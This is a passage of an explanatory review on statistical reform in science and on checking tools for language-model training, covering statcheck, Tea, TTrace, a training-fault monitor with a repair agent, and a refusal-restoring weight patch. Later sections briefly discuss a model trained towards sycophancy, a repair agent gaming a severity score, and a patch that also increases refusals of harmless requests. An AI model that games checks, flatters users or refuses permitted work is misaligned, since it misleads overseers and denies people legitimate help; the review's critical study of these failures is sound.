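The error did not become rarer after their paper, although the paper attracted wide attention and the team had expected a decline. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found converted names in 30.9% of the 11,117 papers they checked from 2014 to 2020. The share was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020.

The second search covered many more journals than the first and caught a form of the error that the first had missed, so the increase from 19.6% to 30.9% does not show that researchers had become more careless. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so the gene name SEPT2, entered in 2016, can end up as 42615 if somebody later changes the format of the column. Such numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files in a sample. The flat trend within the second study is better evidence of whether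 researchers had become more careless, because the method was the same in every year. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing the names, reports date errors in 28 of 81 gene files from June 2022, but those files came from journals where the problem was already known.

Some scientists argue that these errors hardly ever change a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues accept that this is debatable, but see the errors as a sign of how easily mistakes go unnoticed in large spreadsheets. The errors may also do damage later, when other researchers reuse a list that is missing a few genes.

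Better teaching of genetics would not stop Excel from converting gene names to dates, because geneticists already know that SEPT2 is a gene. Knowing about the conversion was not enough either, because in 2016 users could not permanently switch it off and had to remember to format the column as text before entering any names. The makers of LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, changed their spreadsheet so that it does not convert gene names. The committee that names human genes changed the names instead, so SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1.

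## Reforms of statistical practice, measured before and after

Since the 1980s, journal editors and professional bodies have tried to break the null ritual by changing what researchers report. Other researchers have counted what authors reported before and after several of these reforms. The counts show that a determined editor can change what authors report within a few years, but they are much weaker evidence that authors changed how they reasoned.

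### Rothman's rule

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman became an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1984. When he asked authors for revisions, he told them to remove "all references to statistical hypothesis testing and statistical significance" and to report confidence intervals instead. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Its width shows how precise an estimate is, which a p-value does not. If the insurance engineer's new model wins 15 of 20 comparisons, the interval for its true win rate runs from about 51% to 91%. If it wins 150 of 200, the interval runs from about 68% to 81%. Both intervals exclude 50%, but after 20 comparisons the new model could be barely better than the old one or far better.

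Fidler (2006), in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*, reviews what Rothman achieved. She and her colleagues had examined 594 of the journal's articles from 1982 to 2000. The share that relied on p-values alone fell from 63% in 1982 to about 5% in 1986, and the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. The fall was larger than the rise, so some authors seem to have dropped p-values without replacing them with intervals. Rothman was even stricter at *Epidemiology*, which he founded in 1990, and published no significance tests there. In 2000, more than 90% of its articles gave intervals and none gave a p-value. Yet very few authors referred to the intervals when they discussed their results.

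Medical journals in general moved the same way, but more slowly. In 1988 their international committee of editors advised authors not to rely on p-values alone. Silva-Ayçaguer, Suárez-Gil and Fernández-Somoano (2010), in *The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)*, analysed 869 articles from six English and Spanish journals. Between 1995–96 and 2005–06, the share that reported p-values without confidence intervals fell from 41% to 21%, but the share that treated a statistically significant difference as an important one fell only from 80% to 70%. This is a serious mistake because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large enough study.

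An author can also report a confidence interval and use it exactly like a p-value. *Confidence Intervals Don't Change How We Think about Data* (Simonsohn, 2014) examined ten recent articles that used a type of analysis for which psychologists' usual software prints intervals but no p-values. All ten used the interval only to check whether it contained zero, and none discussed the size of the effect or the precision of the estimate. One concluded that there was no effect, although its interval also included large effects. Ten articles from one journal are a small sample, but they show how a reform can backfire, because someone who checks only for zero no longer sees the difference between a p-value of 0.049 and one of 0.0002.

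### What people take an interval to mean

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) adapted Oakes's questionnaire on p-values. Dutch psychologists and students read that a professor had found a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then marked six statements as true or false. The researchers counted all six as false, as in the original questionnaire. The table shows the percentage of participants who accepted each statement.

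| Statement, shortened | First-year students (442) | Researchers (118) |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true average is above 0 is at least 95% | 51 | 38 |
| The probability that the true average is 0 is below 5% | 55 | 47 |
| The null hypothesis that the true average is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73 | 86 |
| There is a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58 | 59 |
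| We can be 95% confident that the true average lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49 | 55 |
| If we repeated the experiment many times, the true average would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66 | 58 |

The last statement is wrong because the true average is fixed. Each repetition would produce a new interval, and 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. Among the researchers, 58% accepted the statement, close to the 60% of Oakes's British academics who thought that a p-value of 0.01 meant 99% of repetitions would succeed. The students, who had not yet taken a course on statistical inference, accepted an average of 3.5 statements, the same as the researchers. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the rest.

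Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six statements, but that figure probably understates how well they understood intervals. Many teachers use the phrase "95% confident" to describe an interval, and a respondent could accept it without holding any clear false belief. A clearer sign of misunderstanding is that 86% accepted the statement about a null hypothesis. The professor had not mentioned one, so many of them were probably treating the interval as a significance test.

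Confidence intervals can make people less likely to conclude from a nonsignificant result that there is no effect. Fidler describes an experiment in which 55 ecology students saw a sizeable effect that was not statistically significant because the study was too small. When they saw the result as a significance test, 44% concluded that there was no effect, compared with 18% when they saw an interval. But among 180 students in other experiments, only 22% picked the right description of a confidence interval from a list, and only 16% knew that it gets narrower as the sample grows. Fidler points out that reformers had promoted intervals for decades, and some disciplines had adopted them, with little research into whether people understood them any better than p-values.

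### Encouragement, a manual and a ban

Psychology's editors mostly asked for less than Rothman did. Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, encouraged authors to replace significance tests with figures with error bars, which show the uncertainty of each average. Researchers later examined 696 of the journal's articles from before, during and after his time. The share with error bars rose to 47% and then declined. Authors rarely used the bars to interpret their results, and nearly all still ran significance tests. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05*, the editors who followed Loftus went back to significance testing.

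In 2001, the American Psychological Association's publication manual called confidence intervals "in general, the best reporting strategy". The Association for Psychological Science's *Statistical Reform in Psychology* describes a survey of ten leading journals from 1998 to 2006, which found that psychologists still relied on significance tests. Over those years, the share of articles with confidence intervals rose from 4% to 11%, and the share with error bars in a figure rose from 11% to 38%. Fidler reports that about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals gave intervals in 2003. Medical researchers had stricter editors, and by 1989 they also had a textbook on intervals that came with software. Comparable books for psychologists did not appear until the 2000s.

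Trafimow and Marks, the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, went further than Rothman. Their *Editorial* (2015) banned p-values and every statement about significance. It also banned confidence intervals, on the grounds that an interval does not give the probability that it contains the true value. Authors had to describe their data thoroughly and report effect sizes. The editors encouraged larger samples but did not require them. They hoped the ban would free authors from rigid thinking and lead to better manuscripts.

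*Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* reviews the 31 articles that the journal published in 2016. Seven of them reported Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. With group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the missing test statistic is

$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}},$$

so the reviewers could calculate the p-values that the authors had left out. Of 64 differences, 32 were not significant at the 5% level. That is not a fault in itself, because an author may report a small difference and claim nothing for it. But some authors did claim more. One article asked whether reading about a protest affects people's belief in justice differently if they identify with the protesters. The estimate of that difference was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.08, which gives an interval from about −0.06 to 0.26 and a p-value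 of about 0.2. The article's title nevertheless presented the difference as a fact. Readers could check this claim only because the authors had happened to print the standard error.

Authors also kept using the old reasoning after the ban. One article used a "c-value", which was a p-value under another name. Most authors first described their differences as if they were following the 5% rule, perhaps because they had run the tests and deleted them before publication. If so, the ban hid their reasoning from readers without changing it. But the review cannot show that the ban made overstatement more common, because it has no comparison group from before the ban and authors who print p-values also overstate their results.

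The ban did not harm authors who had planned well. Lakens (2016) describes an article with eight studies that tested whether people think better of another group after learning that they share a friend with one of its members. The studies found no effect. Because the authors had calculated in advance how many participants they needed to limit the risk of missing a real effect, they could correctly conclude that any effect must be very small.

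### Larger samples

From about 2012, a series of failed attempts to repeat well-known experiments embarrassed psychologists into broader reforms. Reformers called for larger samples, sounder analysis and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) looked for the effects of these reforms in 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024. For each article, his program calculated the share of significant p-values that were barely significant, between 0.01 and 0.05.

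The share of significant results that are barely significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, depends on statistical power. Of 100 tests with 80% power, about 80 give a p-value below 0.05, and about 59 of those are below 0.01. The other 21 are barely significant, and they make up 26% of the significant results. With 50% power the share is 46%, and if there is no real effect it is 80%. Bogdan also cites an analysis of 103 replication attempts, in which 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of findings with higher p-values.

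The share of barely significant results in psychology fell from 32% in the years before 2012 to about 26% in 2024, and it fell in every branch of the field. Different mixtures of studies can produce the same figure, so it does not show that the typical study now has 80% power. If a third of all significant results were false alarms and the rest came from tests with extremely high power, about 27% would be barely significant. The fall is still good news, but it does not show how many published findings are true.

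The growth in samples is easier to interpret. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology was about 80 to 100 people for most of the decade to 2014 and is now about 250. Samples in other fields grew by 50% to 100%. If the true difference between two groups of equal size is 0.4 standard deviations, a study with 90 people in total has a power of about 47%, meaning a 47% chance of detecting the difference, and a study with 250 people has a power of about 88%. Researchers who use the larger sample get the same gain even if they can't explain what power is.

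Better understanding may have contributed little to this change. Samples began to grow quickly around 2015, as online services made it cheap to recruit participants. Bogdan also found that authors at the highest-ranked universities reported slightly more barely significant results than others, and he attributes about two-thirds of this link to their preference for expensive or subtle topics. Researchers at those universities are presumably no worse trained than others, so the cost of data may limit the strength of results more than lack of knowledge does. Rewards have also changed, as articles with few barely significant results now receive more citations and tend to appear in the more prestigious journals, which used to publish weaker results.

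An earlier assessment, Replication Index's *The Lost Decades in Psychological Science* (2020), was more pessimistic. It found no evidence that psychology had solved its old problems or that researchers were following the advice to collect larger samples. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Bogdan had several more years of articles.

### Two large checks published in 2026

The surest way to check a result is to repeat the study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a significant result in the same direction as the original for 49.3% of the papers, and for 49.0% of those in psychology. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A correlation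 of 0.25 means that one quantity accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, and 0.10 means 1%.

Some of the failures may be real effects that are smaller than first reported. The replications had a median power of 99.6% only if each effect was as large as in the original paper. With the median replication sample of 545, a true correlation of 0.10 would be significant only about 65% of the time. Thirteen definitions of success gave replication rates from 29% to 75%. Some effects were also bound to come out smaller, because the project selected only positive findings, which are more likely to be overestimates.

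The project provides little evidence about whether the reforms worked. Success rates did not differ significantly by year of publication (p = 0.14), but this does not prove that nothing had improved, and reading it that way would repeat the mistake Fidler's students made. Many of the papers were also published before samples had grown much. The project does provide a baseline, and a similar project on papers from the 2020s could show whether Bogdan's stronger p-values come from findings that replicate more often.

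A companion project tested how much a study's conclusion depends on the choice of analysis, a problem that larger samples do not fix. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 researchers reanalysed the original data from 100 studies of the same period. At least five of them worked independently on one claim from each study, using whatever analysis they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. Where the project could compare effect estimates, only 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

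Results from large samples varied as much as results from small ones. Analysts who rated their own expertise highly came no closer to the original results, though few rated themselves low. The type of study did seem to matter, as 44% of the new estimates were close to the original in experiments, compared with 28% in observational studies, where analysts usually have more choices to make. Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but analysts must still decide which people to exclude and which statistical model to use. Preregistration stops researchers from picking the analysis that gives the best result, but another competent team might still have planned a different one.

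### Changing the study or changing the report

The most plausible explanation for the difference between these reforms is that they act at different stages of a study. A reporting rule applies after the study is over, and the interval it requires helps only an author or reader who thinks about its width. A larger sample improves the data, so the result is more reliable even if the researcher still misreads the p-value. The eight studies that Lakens describes show that planning the sample size in advance has a similar advantage.

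The evidence for this explanation is strongest on what editors can achieve, because the changes followed editors' arrivals and departures, a pattern that a general change in fashion would not have produced. Articles that relied on p-values alone became rare in the *American Journal of Public Health* soon after Rothman joined, and error bars became rarer in *Memory & Cognition* after Loftus left.

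The benefits of larger samples are harder to establish. Sample sizes grew gradually across all of psychology, leaving no similar unreformed field for comparison, while recruitment became cheaper and journals changed what they rewarded. Researchers may also have learned that a p-value of 0.04 arouses suspicion and become less willing to report one. The evidence for preregistration is weaker still. Bogdan's data do not separate its effect from that of larger samples, and he notes that researchers never make some preregistrations public. The robustness project depended on access to the original data but did not test whether sharing data makes research more reliable.

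The two kinds of reform were also judged by different measures. Critics of the reporting rules asked whether authors reasoned better, while Bogdan counted participants and p-values. Psychologists who recruit 250 people may not understand significance tests any better than those who recruited 90, and Bogdan did not examine whether they do. Simonsohn proposed a better way to test a reporting rule, by imposing it on randomly chosen authors and comparing their articles with everyone else's.

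## Trials of tools that check the work or choose the method

Reforms such as preregistration work only if researchers change their habits. A software tool may require less of its user, because it can check finished work or choose the method beforehand even if the user doesn't know the underlying theory. Researchers have been testing such tools in statistics for about a decade, and similar tools for training language models for the last two years.

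### A spell checker for p-values

The best-studied tool is statcheck, the program that found a mismatched p-value in half of the psychology articles it could read. Anyone can use it for free by uploading a manuscript to a website. The program converts the document to plain text, looks for results in psychology's standard format, and recalculates them (Nuijten and Polanin 2020, *statcheck*).

One article contained the result "*F*(3, 21) = 6.07, *p* = .002". Statcheck calculates a p-value of 0.00384 from the test statistic (6.07) and the degrees of freedom (3 and 21). It reports a mismatch because this rounds to .004. The result is statistically significant at the 0.05 level with either value. The article's first author confirmed the mistake in Schmidt (2016), *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*.

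Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, tested whether journals can use statcheck to keep such errors out of print. They compared two journals that had begun to run it on manuscripts during peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not, before and after the change. Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results. Mismatches declined considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck, and so did the serious mismatches that move a result across the 0.05 threshold.

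Few reforms of statistical practice have been tested against a comparison group, so this is good evidence by the field's standards. But two journals on each side is a small sample, even if they print many articles. Nobody assigned the journals at random, and an editor who adopts statcheck may also be stricter in other ways. Nuijten is one of statcheck's two authors, though registering the analysis in advance left her less room to favour it.

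The measure is also narrow, because Nuijten and Wicherts counted only mismatches among results that software could extract from the text. An author can lower that count by finding and correcting the mistake, by changing whichever number is easiest to change, or by rewriting the result in a form that the software cannot read.

Nobody knows whether most mismatches come from typing errors or from a poor grasp of statistics. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* tested one possible cause, haste, and found no more mismatches in preprints about COVID-19 than in other preprints. A program that checks the arithmetic can find mismatches whatever their cause. PsychOpen, a non-profit publisher, also uses statcheck to find errors before publication.

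### False alarms and missed errors

Schmidt, a psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern, learned of his mistake through an unwelcome check of his work. In 2016 a project run by statcheck's developers scanned thousands of published papers, including two of his, and posted the results on PubPeer, a website where people discuss possible faults in research. Schmidt compared the reports on his papers with his own records.

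| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the paper | 98 | 82 |
| Tests that statcheck read | 86 | 51 |
| Real errors it reported | 4 | 1 |
| Correct results it reported as errors | 14 | 16 |

Most of the false alarms came from corrected p-values. Researchers often have to correct a p-value, for example because they ran several tests or because their data break one of a test's assumptions. Many then report the corrected p-value next to the uncorrected test statistic, so the two numbers no longer match.

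Suppose a researcher runs five tests, and one gives *t*(28) = 2.47, with a p-value of 0.02. With five tests she has five chances of a false alarm, so she applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. She reports "*t*(28) = 2.47, *p* = .10", and statcheck flags a serious error. A colleague who has never heard of the correction reports "*p* = .02" for the same test, and statcheck finds no error, although this analysis is worse.

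Nuijten and colleagues had argued in their original study that such corrections are rare, because the word "Bonferroni" appeared in only 0.3% of the papers they scanned. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his own computer, though he admits that this collection is not typical. He also cites a reanalysis by Daniël Lakens, which found that the printed p-value was higher than the recalculated one in about a third of the mismatches in the large scan. A correction raises the p-value, so even if all of these were proper corrections, about two-thirds of the mismatches would need another explanation.

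To avoid this problem, Nuijten and Polanin recommend dividing the threshold by five instead of multiplying the p-value by five. The researcher then reports "*p* = .02" as not significant and explains that she required 0.01. The decision is the same under either method, but this way the reported p-value matches the test statistic.

The two sides also disagree about how many errors statcheck misses. Its developers compared its results with hand checks of 1,120 tests and reported that it caught between 85.3% and 100% of the errors, depending on the settings. Schmidt used the same data and concluded that it caught 52%, finding 29 errors and missing about 27. He also counted 19 false alarms.

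Both figures can be right, because the developers' figure covers only the tests that Statcheck read, while Schmidt's covers all of them. Statcheck failed to read 435 of the 1,120 tests. Schmidt estimates that 5% of all the tests were wrong, so about 22 of the 27 missed errors were probably among those 435. That would leave 5 missed among the tests it did read, which means it caught 29 out of 34, or 85.3%, the bottom of the developers' range. An author needs the developers' figure to judge whether a "consistent" verdict is reliable, and Schmidt's to judge whether the whole manuscript is free of mismatches.

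The developers also report an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%. This is less impressive than it looks, because if 95% of tests are correct, a program that approved every test would be 95% accurate.

Statcheck finds about 60% of the tests in typical psychology journals, according to its developers' web page. It does worse elsewhere. When Nuijten and Polanin ran it on 402 reviews that combine earlier studies, it found results it could read in only 87.

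Statcheck can miss a result because of a small difference in typing. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried the program on 187 short examples. It ignored results with a semicolon in place of a comma, or square brackets in place of round ones. It also ignored an example with a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, although neither value can exceed 1. Böschen invented these examples, so they do not show how often each problem occurs. He has also written a rival program for extracting results. He accepts that the gaps may matter little to authors and journals that follow the standard format strictly.

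### A program that chooses the test

Statcheck is used after the researcher has chosen a test. In *Tea*, Jun, Daum and colleagues (2019) tried to automate that choice. Tea is a free Python library. Its user supplies the data and describes the variables, the study design, her assumptions and her hypothesis, but never names a test. In the paper's example, a criminologist with no training in statistics wants to know whether people in southern US states were more likely to go to prison in 1960 than people elsewhere.

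Tea stores the conditions each statistical test requires, such as data that follow a bell curve or two groups that vary equally. It uses a solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying logical rules, to find every test whose conditions hold, and then runs them all. If no test qualifies, Tea resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies.

Jun and colleagues compared Tea's choices with 12 worked examples from two popular textbooks. Tea chose the textbook's test in nine. In the other three, it found that the data did not follow a bell curve and chose a test that does not need one. It reached the textbook's conclusion about significance in all 12.

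They also ran the other tests that a beginner might have picked, and the choice of test changed the conclusion in only two of the 12 examples. In one, researchers had measured the same people twice. The correct test gives a p-value of 0.031, but a test for two separate groups gives 0.107, so a beginner who chose it would have missed the effect. In the other, the correct test gives 0.034 and one that wrongly assumes a bell curve gives 0.056. Textbook authors may prefer clear examples, so the choice could matter more often with real data.

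Tea treats its user's stated assumptions as facts. It also treats every row as a separate observation unless the user identifies the column that shows which rows belong to the same person. A beginner who forgets to identify that column could therefore make the same mistake that hid the effect in the textbook example. Jun and colleagues did not test Tea on beginners, and they say such a study is still needed.

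Tea's defaults also keep much of Gigerenzer's null ritual. Unless the user chooses otherwise, Tea tests a null hypothesis of no relationship at the 5% level. It does add effect sizes and corrections for multiple tests where they apply, both of which the ritual leaves out.

Neither program can detect that a researcher has asked the wrong question. Suppose the insurance engineer wants to know whether customers understand the new assistant better, but tests whether a colleague prefers its answers. The colleague prefers them in 150 of 200 comparisons. Tea could pick a suitable test and statcheck could confirm that the numbers agree, but she still wouldn't know whether customers understand the new assistant better.

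### Comparing a training program with a trusted copy

TTrace is the closest equivalent to statcheck for model training. Like statcheck, it looks for contradictions between numbers that should agree. It checks software that splits a model across several processors. This software needs extra code to divide the work and combine the results, and a mistake in that code often doesn't cause a crash.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs one training step twice from the same weights and data, once with the program split across processors and once with a simpler version on one processor. It then compares the numbers that each layer of the model passes on, which is a much finer check than comparing the loss.

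Two correct programs never agree exactly, because computers round their results and the errors build up from layer to layer. TTrace estimates how large the differences should be by running the one-processor version again with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. If a layer produces $A$ in one run and $B$ in the other, the relative difference is

$$\frac{\lVert A-B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}.$$

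If a split program's differences are far above this level, it probably contains a fault. To find the fault, TTrace gives each layer a fresh input that is identical in both versions, so an error in one layer cannot spread to the next.

Jiang and colleagues tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, a widely used training library from NVIDIA, and on a companion library. TTrace detected all 11 silent bugs they had collected from public reports, plus three that nobody had reported. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time the paper appeared. The new bugs are the stronger evidence that TTrace works, because the researchers could not have designed the tool around them.

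TTrace is also fast. One of the known bugs made the program look up the wrong vectors for some words. TTrace detected it in one training step and 54 seconds, while someone watching the loss would have needed about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to see a 3% difference.

But TTrace can only detect differences between the results of two programs, so it will miss a mistake that both contain. It would have missed the wrong ratio in TRL's GRPO tool, because a run on one processor would have used the same faulty line. The approach is better suited to errors in gradient accumulation, because the engineer can compare the results of processing a batch whole and in parts.

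The current version of the tool does not support TRL, and Jiang and colleagues tested it on general training code, not on preference tuning. The model also has to be small enough to run on one processor, but this matters less because bugs in the code that splits a model across processors often show up with a small model too.

### Watching the curves, and an agent that repairs the run

Other faults disrupt training but leave the code intact. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to monitor reinforcement learning for such faults. It learns from healthy runs how the reward, the KL divergence, answer length and several other quantities normally change during training. It then gives each new run a severity score based on how far it departs from that pattern, identifies the likely fault, and has an AI agent try to repair it.

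The test of the system used 768 training runs with planted faults of 16 types, and another 11 runs with none, all on an arithmetic-style task. In some of the faulty runs the reward was too high; in others the model wrote empty answers or the KL divergence rose sharply. Each type of fault had an easy version with obvious effects and a hard version with subtler ones.

The detector found 79% of the easy faults and 59% of the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues summarise its performance with F1, a score that combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are right. The F1 score was 88% for easy faults and 74% for hard ones. F1 is almost meaningless here because, with so few healthy runs, a program that called every run faulty would have scored about 98% and 99%.

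The published percentages imply that the detector raised a false alarm on one of the 11 healthy runs. If 10 of an engineer's 100 runs had hard faults and the other 90 were healthy, she would get about six true alarms and eight false ones at these rates. A false-alarm rate based on 11 runs is very uncertain, which is a reason to read the model's answers before trusting an alarm or its absence.

The test was also easier than real training. Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs in which the planted fault had produced its expected signs in the records. This excluded faults that left no such signs, which are the ones an engineer most needs help with. The runs were also short, typically 20 or 40 steps, whereas in the case Verma described, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

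The system was worse at naming faults than at noticing them. It scored 86% for naming the easy faults and 42% for naming the hard ones.

The last stage comes closest to tuning without a human engineer. An agent built on a commercial language model reads the diagnosis, changes the training settings and reruns the training. Zhang and colleagues count a repair as successful if it lowers the severity score.

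| Planted fault | Repairs that lowered the severity score | Median change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Tools or environment | 73% | Fell 13% |
| Generation of answers | 60% | Fell 18% |
| Reward | 40% | Rose 63% |
| Size and stability of updates | 27% | Rose 27% |
| Linking rewards to earlier steps | 27% | Rose 38% |
| All | 46% | Rose 6% |

The agent made things worse slightly more often than it made them better. The successes are hard to interpret because severity varies from run to run, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the repairs with starting again on the old settings. A lower severity score also does not prove that the finished model gives better answers. They call this part of their work preliminary, and a stronger language model might do better.

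The system would also miss a run that trains smoothly towards the wrong goal. In a healthy run the reward rises steadily, the KL divergence stays within bounds and the answers become gradually less varied. The training run for OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o could have produced curves like these, since the problem seems to have been the balance between the reward signals.

### Trial runs

An engineer can check her settings without special software by training several versions briefly and comparing their answers. The experiments on DPO settings by Mahadik and colleagues suggest that this is better than copying numbers from a paper, but they did not test whether a short run predicts the result of a long one. It may not, since the best settings for the two largest models became the worst when the data changed and the run became shorter.

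The engineer would therefore be wise to train her best two or three candidates to full length before choosing one. Some damage also appears late in training, as did most of the safety loss in the run that Wang and colleagues tracked.

### A patch for lost refusals

Han and Takahashi used public models to test a patch that is meant to restore refusals without further training. They give the original chat model harmful and harmless prompts and record the average signals inside the model for each kind. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly separates requests the model should refuse from those it should answer. The patch is a small change to the weights along that direction. A company can load it like an adapter, remove it, and use the same patch on every variant of that chat model.

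The table shows the average change in each score after patching, in points out of 100. Higher is better in every column.

| Variants patched | Harmful requests not met | Hacking requests not met | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of Llama, 1 billion | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Four of Qwen, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Four of Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
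| Four of Qwen, 27 billion | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patched models complied with fewer harmful requests, but in every group they also refused more harmless ones. Refusals of harmless requests increased most among the largest models. The averages also do not show that three of the eight small Llama variants ended with overall scores 1.1 to 2.0 points lower than before.

The results depend heavily on how the direction is calculated. One standard method raised the small Qwen models' score on hacking requests by 26.8 points, but cut the share of harmless requests they answered by 21.8 points. The choice of harmless prompts also mattered. When Han and Takahashi replaced test-style prompts with everyday instructions from Alpaca for Vikhr-Instruct, one of the three Llama variants that got worse, the overall change went from −1.8 points to +0.5. An engineer who downloads a finished patch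 inherits these choices without seeing them.

The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends on the judges. When Han and Takahashi used each of their three judging models alone, the safety gain sometimes became a loss. Some answers received a different verdict after patching even though their opening words were almost the same as before. Han and Takahashi also built the patch with about 60% of the prompts in each test set and measured its effect on the rest, so the results do not show how it handles other kinds of harmful request. A patch that strengthens refusals can also weaken them if someone reverses its sign, so Han and Takahashi want to control its release.

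### When passing becomes the aim

A tool of this kind could become another ritual in Gigerenzer's sense, and there are signs of this with statcheck. Schmidt noticed researchers on Twitter boasting of a "health certificate" because their papers had passed. He pointed out that some of them might have had reason to worry, since a paper that leaves out a necessary correction passes more easily than one that includes it.

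A failed check can be misread in the same way. The reports on PubPeer carried a warning that a person had to inspect each result, but the project posted them without anyone reading the papers. The German Psychological Society objected and demanded that the incorrect reports be removed. About seven months later, Schmidt wrote that even demonstrably wrong reports had not been corrected.

These are anecdotes. Nobody seems to have measured whether authors check their work less carefully once it passes statcheck, or whether reviewers put too much trust in papers that pass. Nuijten describes the program modestly in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, comparing it to noticing that "2 plus 4 equals 5" is wrong without knowing which of the three numbers to change.

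Using a tool without thinking is not always harmful. People run a spell checker mechanically, and their spelling improves. Some of the authors and editors in the trial by Nuijten and Wicherts probably used statcheck the same way, and mismatches still became rarer. Mechanical use becomes harmful when people treat a pass as evidence of something the tool didn't check, such as whether an analysis is sound or a model is safe.

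That risk is greater in model training, where a program can be set to keep trying until it passes. The repair agent of Zhang and colleagues counts as successful when the severity score falls. If a company let such an agent change settings until the alarm stopped, it would be selecting runs that the detector does not flag, and some of them would still be faulty. Reward models fail in the same way when a model is trained too hard to raise their scores. A company that tested safety patches only on harmful prompts would have approved the patch in all four groups of models and learned about the extra refusals from its customers.

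Checking tools would be less likely to create a false sense of security if they reported what they had not checked. Statcheck lists only the results it can extract, so an author sees a clean table and has to work out what is missing. If the program also estimated how many results it had missed, she would know roughly how much was left to check by hand. Similarly, a fault detector for training could state, next to its verdict, that it checked the training curves but none of the model's answers.

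## How far the comparison with statistics holds

The history of significance testing is evidence about preference tuning only if preference tuning shares the features that caused trouble in significance testing. The argument that it does has five premises.

1. Significance testing needs judgement, but textbooks and software turned it into a procedure that people can follow without any.
2. Many people who followed the procedure misunderstood it, and many published papers contained errors.
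3. The misunderstanding caused a large share of the errors.
4. Preference tuning has the same features that let this happen.
5. Engineers do not find and correct their errors much faster than scientists did.

If all five hold, engineers who do not understand preference tuning are probably releasing many faulty models, and would release fewer if they understood it. The surveys and audits of applied statistics support the first two, but the other three are less certain.

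### Copied defaults and a single number

Both methods come in ready-made forms that let the user skip the hard decisions. A psychologist who follows the null ritual never states a second hypothesis, and an engineer who runs TRL's quick-start script never chooses $\beta$ or a stopping point.

People in both fields also copy settings from work unlike their own. Brain researchers kept requiring clusters of at least ten voxels after their voxels had become smaller. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants of its loss, using each method's published default settings because practitioners usually do the same. The plain DPO runs matched TRL's defaults for $\beta$, learning rate and number of passes, although Li used separate software. Yet Mahadik and colleagues concluded from their grid that engineers need to tune such settings for each model,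 dataset and goal.

Benchmark scores have partly filled the role of the 5% significance level, at least in research. In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024), Lambert complained that people mostly used preference tuning to raise scores on automatic chat tests such as AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers. Some papers reported that 7-billion-parameter models beat GPT-4, a claim he did not believe. Models tuned this way often wrote longer answers, and AlpacaEval's makers eventually added a correction for length.

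Psychologists kept the 5% level for decades, whereas machine-learning researchers revise or replace a benchmark once people learn to exploit it. A benchmark also has no fixed pass mark. Companies seem to depend on benchmarks less than researchers do, judging by the interviews of van der Maden and colleagues. For the insurance engineer, the closest equivalent of "p < 0.05" is a falling loss. The comparison is weakest on whether people think the result proves more than it does, which the surveys in psychology measured best, because nobody has asked engineers this about a falling loss.

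Some machine-learning researchers also repeat the old mistakes with significance tests. None of the 19 variants in Li's study scored significantly higher than plain DPO on school mathematics, and Li concluded that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. But the best variant scored 4.1 points higher, with a p-value of 0.013. This difference missed significance only because Li had lowered the threshold to 0.0026 to allow for 19 comparisons.

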